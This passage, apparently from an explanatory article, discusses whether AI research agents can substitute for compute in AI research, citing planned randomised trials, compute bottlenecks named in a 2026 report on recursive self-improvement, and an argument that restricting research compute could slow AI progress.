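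A company could get a cleaner answer by randomly assigning more agents to some teams and more chips to others. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to estimate how well labour replaces compute. Such a trial would have to count the compute that the agents themselves use, because thousands of AI researchers would need chips even when they aren't running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to shortages of inference and training compute, as well as experimental compute, as possible bottlenecks.

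Companies are unlikely to hold research compute steady voluntarily, because compute becomes more valuable as their agents improve. If Tadepalli is right, a government that wanted to slow AI research by limiting chips would have to restrict how many a company could use for research. He also concludes that his result supports regulations restricting research compute.
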